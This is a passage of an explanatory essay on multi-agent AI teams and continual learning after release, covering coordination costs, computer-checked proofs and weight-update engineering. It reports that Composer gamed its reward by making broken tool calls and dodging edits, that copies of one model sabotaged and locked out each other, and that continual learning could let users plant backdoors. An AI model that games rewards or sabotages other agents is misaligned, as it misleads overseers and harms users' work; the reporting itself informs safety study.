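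Amdahl's law also leaves out coordination work. If all agents write to each other, ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Sending all messages through a lead agent reduces the thousand agents' connections to 999, but the lead then has a great deal to read. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of agents built web applications, tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and higher in larger teams.

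### How well teams do

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more compute. According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many as a chat. On a separate test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from how it was organised. The team also had coordination problems. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and sub-agents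 repeated each other's searches when the lead's instructions were vague. The lead also had to wait for the slowest sub-agent before continuing.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four agents, giving both equal computing budgets. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Some teams had a lead agent, some had agents message each other as equals, some combined the two, and some had agents work separately until the end. The table shows how the best and worst team designs compared with one agent.

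| Tasks | Success of one agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |

Across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. In financial analysis, agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately. The Minecraft tasks had few steps, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe and placing the stones. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though any agent could see both at once. The team used up its budget on messages.

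Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They base this threshold on only six sets of tasks, and the office tasks don't quite fit it. They also used models from 2025. Better models would pass the threshold on more tasks, but people would also give them harder ones. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* likewise warns that developers often use teams where a single agent would do better.

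By 2026, models had become better at working together, as Epoch AI had expected in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), which argued that developers would soon train models for teamwork and rely less on elaborate instructions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to write a computer game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents changed the same files, and most of their changes conflicted and never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work, though the games were bad whichever model wrote them.

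Giving agents roles made little difference in that experiment, but Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a different experience. Without assigned roles, its agents chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts. Cursor then had one agent plan the work, another take responsibility for carrying it out, and others do individual tasks.

In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and shared their findings on a forum. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But the separate agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Within the core code, both methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found some that the other missed.

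Agents with the same weights and similar instructions tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In an experiment with a shared job queue, every agent tried to get its own jobs through by sending requests repeatedly. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Two very long proofs

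In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in a 129-page paper in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only if it includes every step that mathematicians leave out. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the work to 7–17 August. The agents produced 13 million lines of Lean and about 6 billion output tokens. At 100 tokens a second, a single session would have needed almost two years to generate that many tokens.

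According to Anthropic's account of the proof, the early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, helped build (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could use the graph to find a statement that was ready to prove, then work on it in a separate file. The agents proved 30,300 theorems, using an average of about 200,000 output tokens each, so a typical theorem was small enough for one or a few sessions.

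Lean also reduced how much the agents had to communicate. Once Lean had accepted a proof, any agent could use the theorem without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, played a small part, giving occasional instructions about what to prove first.

Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a lead agent and 999 helpers that shared a code repository and a database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. Each agent had its own virtual machine. In earlier trials with 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

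The new team finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, and wrote a third as many output tokens. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a bigger team, because the agents also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Each agent averaged only about 19 output tokens a second, so the agents probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for each other's results.

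In October, the company Axiom Math completed an even longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result has 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the initial plan they gave the agents and lists 100 milestones.

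The work exposed 34 significant problems in the literature, so the plan could not simply follow it. The most serious was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the final proof takes another route. A gap in one argument can affect every result that depends on it, so the agents couldn't treat the pieces as completely separate jobs.

Both projects suited a team unusually well because mathematicians had already divided the arguments into thousands of smaller results, and Lean could check each one. By contrast, no program could check whether the game that Anthropic's agents wrote was fun to play.

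### How far a team is a single system

The thousand agents in the second Fermat proof sent their requests through a gateway to Claude's API, the interface that software developers use, so the serving system could treat them as a thousand separate sessions. The agents did not share one computation as the chips in a replica do. One agent's work affected another's only after the first agent had written it down and the second had read it. The agents may not have needed much hardware. At the earlier estimate of 300 sessions per rack for Kimi K2.6 with long contexts, a thousand agents would fit on three or four racks, though Anthropic's model may need more.

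The instances came closer to one shared memory, since all of them could read and write the same database and code. But an agent can use only what it has read into its own context, and information can get lost before it reaches that context. Anthropic tested this by dividing the facts about a decision among four agents, so that the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice. After discussion, groups running Mythos 5 voted for the right choice about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

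The agents added theorems to a shared library, and the second team took its 47 lemmas from there. A new session could use these results, but proving them had not changed the model's weights.

These projects were most unified in who controlled them. Anthropic and Axiom each chose the goal, ran the agents and could stop them, and the second Fermat team also had a lead agent that assigned the work. But sharing weights doesn't by itself give agents a common purpose. In another of its 2026 experiments, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They took each other for saboteurs, locked each other out of accounts and wrote programs that kept shutting down each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never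 settled.

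## What happens if models keep learning after release

A model's replicas are interchangeable as long as its weights stay fixed, as Claude's did while a thousand agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem. The router can send a request to any replica, and the replicas don't need to exchange anything because none has learned anything the others haven't.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release, would change some of this. How much would change depends on where the provider stores what the model learns. It could use text files, the next version of the shared weights, a private set of weights for each customer, or the weights of all replicas at once.

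### Notes and memory files

An agent can write what it has learned to a file, and the software around the model can put that file into the context of the next session. The weights stay the same, so any replica can serve that session. The user can also read the file, correct it, or give it to another company's model. Coding agents do something similar within a long task. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) describes this summary as functionally the same as a memory file.

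The model has to judge which notes matter. According to the same post, Kimi K2.5 tends to treat notes at the start of its context as important even when they have nothing to do with the question. In one test, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples, while Kimi always mentioned it.

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that some skills may be impossible to teach through written notes. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has also never played. No student learns to play, however good the instructions become. Patel also found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary of their earlier work left out the reason for it.

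A provider could instead keep all of an agent's experience in the context, but that takes a lot of memory. An agent whose work adds 40,000 tokens a day would accumulate 5 million tokens in six months, or about 125 working days. In Llama 3 70B, the KV cache for a single session of that length would take up 1.6 terabytes, the combined memory of 20 H100s. Newer designs need less, but the cache still grows with every day of work.

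A model's weights stay the same size as it learns, while its KV cache grows with every token it reads. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* compares how much each stores per token in the same model. The model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, were trained on 15 trillion tokens, so they hold about 0.075 bits per token. The KV cache holds 35 million times as much per token. The gap partly reflects how little a model remembers of any particular training text. But a model doesn't need to keep all that detail to learn a job, just as a person doesn't need a transcript of every workday.

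### Retraining on everyone's experience

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on people's reactions to its suggestions.

Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for each accepted suggestion, −0.25 for each rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

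0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion, among other things. Training then makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

This method needs reactions to the current model, because the mathematics behind it doesn't hold for suggestions from an older version. Cursor therefore releases new weights, collects reactions and trains again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrive. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but saw fewer that they didn't want.

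Cursor now does the same with Composer, its coding agent, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The gains were smaller in a test on users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to earn rewards without being useful. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

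This is close to Drexler's fleet of self-driving cars, but with only hours between updates. Between updates, the replicas are as separate as before. A lesson also has to appear in many sessions to have much effect. Patel notes that the successful products of this kind all teach the model one thing that millions of users share. The way a particular company organises its files comes up too rarely to have much effect.

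### Weights for each customer

A provider could train a separate version of the model for each customer to learn such things, and load it whenever that customer has work. Cursor is looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each customer then needs its own replica, unless the changes fit into a small adapter.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* puts the efficient batch size for a model like DeepSeek-V3 at over 2,400 sessions. The formula used earlier gives about 5,500 on an H100. A large company might keep that many sessions running, but a person with private weights could pay over a hundred times as much per token as someone who shares a model. Storage would also become a problem, since a million private copies of a trillion-weight model would take up a million terabytes at 8 bits per weight.

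One customer also provides very little data. An office worker might have a few dozen sessions in a week, while Tab learns from tens of millions of requests per round.

Private weights would also be hard to move to a new model. Changes to one model's weights don't fit another's, so when a better base model comes out, each customer's version would have to learn the same things again, perhaps from saved transcripts. Switching providers would be harder for the same reason. Patel compares switching to dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a new one from scratch.

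### One update for every replica

A provider could also keep one set of weights for everybody and update it continuously. The replicas would send transcripts of their sessions to a central training cluster and get new weights back every hour, or even every minute. Transcripts are small, but the new weights for a model with a trillion weights would take up a terabyte at 8 bits each.

That is less of a problem than it seems, because each chip needs only its own share of the weights. In a replica of 64 chips, the share is about 16 gigabytes. If each chip receives 50 gigabytes a second, the update takes

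1,000 GB / (64 × 50 GB/s) ≈ 0.3 seconds.

Replicas that have the new weights can pass them on, so the number of updated replicas can double in each round. Ten rounds are enough to update about a thousand replicas and take around three seconds. Some clusters have slower networks. In the test machines in *TensorHub* (2026), eight chips share four links, so each chip gets 25 gigabytes a second and these times double.

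Reinforcement learning systems already update running copies of a model during training. One group of chips trains the model, while another uses it to attempt tasks and needs the new weights after each training step. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a method that updates a trillion-weight model in 1.3 seconds. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) reports a much longer update time for a smaller model of 125 billion weights.

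| System | Update | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation above | 1 trillion weights to 64 chips | 0.3 seconds |
| *fabric-lib* | 1 trillion weights to 128 chips | 1.3 seconds |
| Yao and He | 260 GB to three servers | 15–18 seconds |
| Older methods, according to *fabric-lib* | 1 trillion weights | tens to hundreds of seconds |

The older methods collect all the weights on one chip before sending them out, so the whole model has to pass through a single link. At 50 gigabytes a second, a terabyte of weights takes at least 20 seconds to send. With *fabric-lib*, each training chip sends its part of the model straight to the chips that need it.

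Each update in Yao and He's system takes 15 to 18 seconds, of which the network accounts for only about 0.7. The model can't generate text during an update, but a full round of training takes 22 minutes, so the pauses take up about 1% of the time. Memory caused more trouble. All six copies of the model crashed at the first update because KV caches had taken up the space the incoming weights needed. Yao and He then set aside less memory for caches.

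Replicas don't all have to stop at once to update. In *RLBoost* (2025), each one fetches new weights by itself while the others keep working. Distance is a bigger obstacle because links between data centres are slower, but an update can be much smaller than the model. *AuroraRL* (2026) reduced the data sent per update 79-fold for a model with 8 billion weights, from about 16 gigabytes to 0.2. Training over ordinary long-distance links was then only 9% slower than in a single data centre. If the updates of a trillion-weight model shrank as much, a ten-gigabit-per-second link could carry one in about ten seconds.

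Bandwidth is therefore not the main obstacle to hourly updates. Even an 18-second pause every hour would take up only 0.5% of a replica's time. Training would use more resources, because it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. A provider would probably train on only a small selection of the model's inputs and outputs.

### What each update disturbs

New weights make every existing KV cache out of date. In early 2025, DeepSeek's seven decode replicas were each writing about 13,000 answers at once, with an average context of 5,000 tokens. Rebuilding all those caches after an update would have meant processing 455 million tokens. The prefill machines would have needed 65 seconds at their usual speed, but that speed counts tokens read from a cache. Without those tokens, the job would have taken nearly two and a half minutes. One update an hour would therefore use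 2% to 4% of prefill capacity. If updates came every minute, the machines could not rebuild the caches before the next one arrived.

Updates add more compute per session for coding agents, because after an update between two turns, the next request needs about 25 times as much prefill as usual.

A provider could use the old caches with the new weights. After a small update the old keys and values would be nearly right, but each answer would come from an untested mixture of two versions. The provider could also keep some replicas on the old version until their sessions end. This would work well for short conversations, since nearly all reuse of a cache happens within 15 minutes. An agent that works for days would have to change versions at some point, which would require a full prefill.

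Customers' secrets are harder to protect in shared weights than in caches. A provider can keep each customer's cache separate and delete it, but it can't do the same with what the model's weights store from each customer. If the model learned about a planned merger from a law firm's sessions, someone at another company might get it to reveal the plan. To remove that information reliably, the provider would have to go back to an earlier version and repeat the later training without those sessions.

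Patel also asks how a provider would stop users from planting backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to some trigger. A thousand malicious requests would be 0.004% of the 25 million in one of Tab's training rounds, but if the trigger is a phrase that nobody else uses, honest users' data would do little to correct the behaviour.

Today's methods offer some protection against both problems because they need many examples to learn something. A fact that comes up in one session leaves little trace. Continual learning is meant to remove this limitation. A model that can learn a company's habits from a week of work could learn its secrets, or an attacker's trick, just as quickly.

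Frequent updates also leave less time for testing. Cursor runs automated tests on every version of Composer before release. One version every five hours is about 1,750 a year. Suppose a serious fault gets past the tests once in a thousand releases. A company with six releases a year has a 0.6% chance of such a fault each year, and one with 1,750 has an 83% chance. Small updates are probably less risky than large ones, so the real difference should be smaller. A provider can also try each version on a few replicas first. But OpenAI's trial with users didn't stop the release of a version of GPT-4o that flattered them, and problems that build up over many small updates may be even harder to spot.

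The abstract of a 2025 keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that many methods for testing a model and shaping its behaviour assume that it doesn't change afterwards. Patel argues that if the model changes every day, monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense than one big check before release.

### Learning without forgetting

A model that trains on something new tends to get worse at other things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Average scores can hide it. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. Its average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points even though 3.56% of its answers changed from right to wrong, because another 3.61% changed from wrong to right.

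How much a model forgets depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Cho and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to judge whether Chinese texts support or oppose a claim:

| Learning rate | Change on the new task (percentage points) | Earlier correct answers kept on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | 97% |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | 95% |
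| 0.000001 | +10.5 | 90% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | 82% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | 33% |

Each row is an average of only two runs, and the two in the second row differed widely from each other. Still, the gentlest training gave the best result on the new task and preserved the most.

Practice on old tasks helps too. Before an update, Cho and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model write questions and answers in four areas, then mixed these with the new material. Qwen3-4B kept 96% of its earlier correct answers on tests from outside those areas, compared with 93% when the practice covered only two areas. Even small losses can add up over many updates. If every update kept 96% and the losses were random, half the answers would be gone after 17 updates, or less than four days at Composer's pace. Real losses may be smaller, because later training can restore some answers.

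Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that much of the damage is in one small part of the model, the weights it uses to score each token as a possible next token. The damage affects tokens that rarely appear in the new training text. A small change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights, without making them worse at the new material. Combining this change with training on old data removed about 80% of the forgetting in one test.

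In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the model as its own teacher. One copy is given a question and a worked example, and another is given only the question. The second copy writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the first copy's. Because the model learns from its own answers, it changes less than it would by imitating someone else's text. A model with 7 billion weights learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn and remained good at all three. With ordinary fine-tuning, it quickly got worse at each skill when training moved on to the next.

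Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which had happened after its original training.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the context, no training | 91% | 100% |

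Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and some forgetting remains. It also requires a model that learns well from examples in its context. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with a 7-billion-weight model and seven points better with a 14-billion-weight model.

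That trend is encouraging for large models, but *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system that learns from feedback on its work, cites earlier research in which larger models forgot more. The models in these experiments had at most 14 billion weights, so it isn't clear what would happen with a trillion. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident, and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company to build AI that keeps learning.

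### Will copies merge or drift apart?

Patel argues in a 2025 essay that AI models capable of continual learning could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", which people who learn different jobs cannot do. One AI would then be learning every job in the economy at once, and Patel thinks it might quickly become superintelligent even without better algorithms.

In November 2025 he put this argument to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Sutskever also expected companies to release AI that still has a lot to learn, like a brilliant 15-year-old who goes on to become a programmer or a doctor. Sutskever thought this could lead to very rapid economic growth, but he expected several such AIs to appear at about the same time.

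Merging works better for common lessons than for rare ones. The simplest method is to average the weights of versions that started from the same model, which often preserves much of what they learned. If a provider averages a thousand versions, a change that all of them learned survives in full, but one that only a single version learned shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Training one model on everybody's transcripts has a similar weakness as long as models need many examples to learn something. To learn every job from its copies, an AI would need a method that keeps what only a few of them have learned.

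Others doubt that the weights need to change at all. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei said that ordinary training plus learning within a long context "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. Coding agents, for example, can read a whole codebase at the start of a task, so he said few users complain that the model is new to the company. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already in the code.

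Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He says few people have ever given a model all the relevant material from their work. His whole newsletter archive would come to about 500,000 tokens, which some models could already read at once. He expects better memory and search to produce something that looks just like continual learning. The disaster questions partly support him, since the model did best with the right article in its context. But the test always supplied the right article, and the questions covered facts rather than skills. If Lambert is right, the weights can stay fixed between releases, and sessions will differ only in what they read.

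Patel's *8 Predictions*, from August 2026, also describes how models would become less alike if they learned from different work. He counts fewer than five prominent AI "minds" today, all quite similar because they trained on much the same data. Because private weights are so expensive to run for one person, large companies would probably have their own models long before everyone did.

Patel expects providers to find a way to merge these private versions back into the main model eventually. Customers may object, since a company might be happy to combine what its own departments have taught the model but less happy to share it with competitors. He thinks AI developers will offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions and may keep their best models from those who refuse. Developers would also have a reason to release models sooner, because a model can't learn from customers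 until they use it. Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it to the public, which with continual learning would have meant four months without learning from customers.

Forecasts of when models will be able to keep learning after release vary. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. In December 2025, he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website that the first versions would be only partly successful and that learning as well as a person might take another five to ten years. He therefore did not expect whichever company made progress first to get far ahead of all the others. In a 2026 essay, he described how such learning might work by the end of 2027. An AI would spend a week on a project, the user would give it a thumbs-up, and the base model would then absorb what it had learned. Amodei saw a good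 chance of a solution within a year or two.
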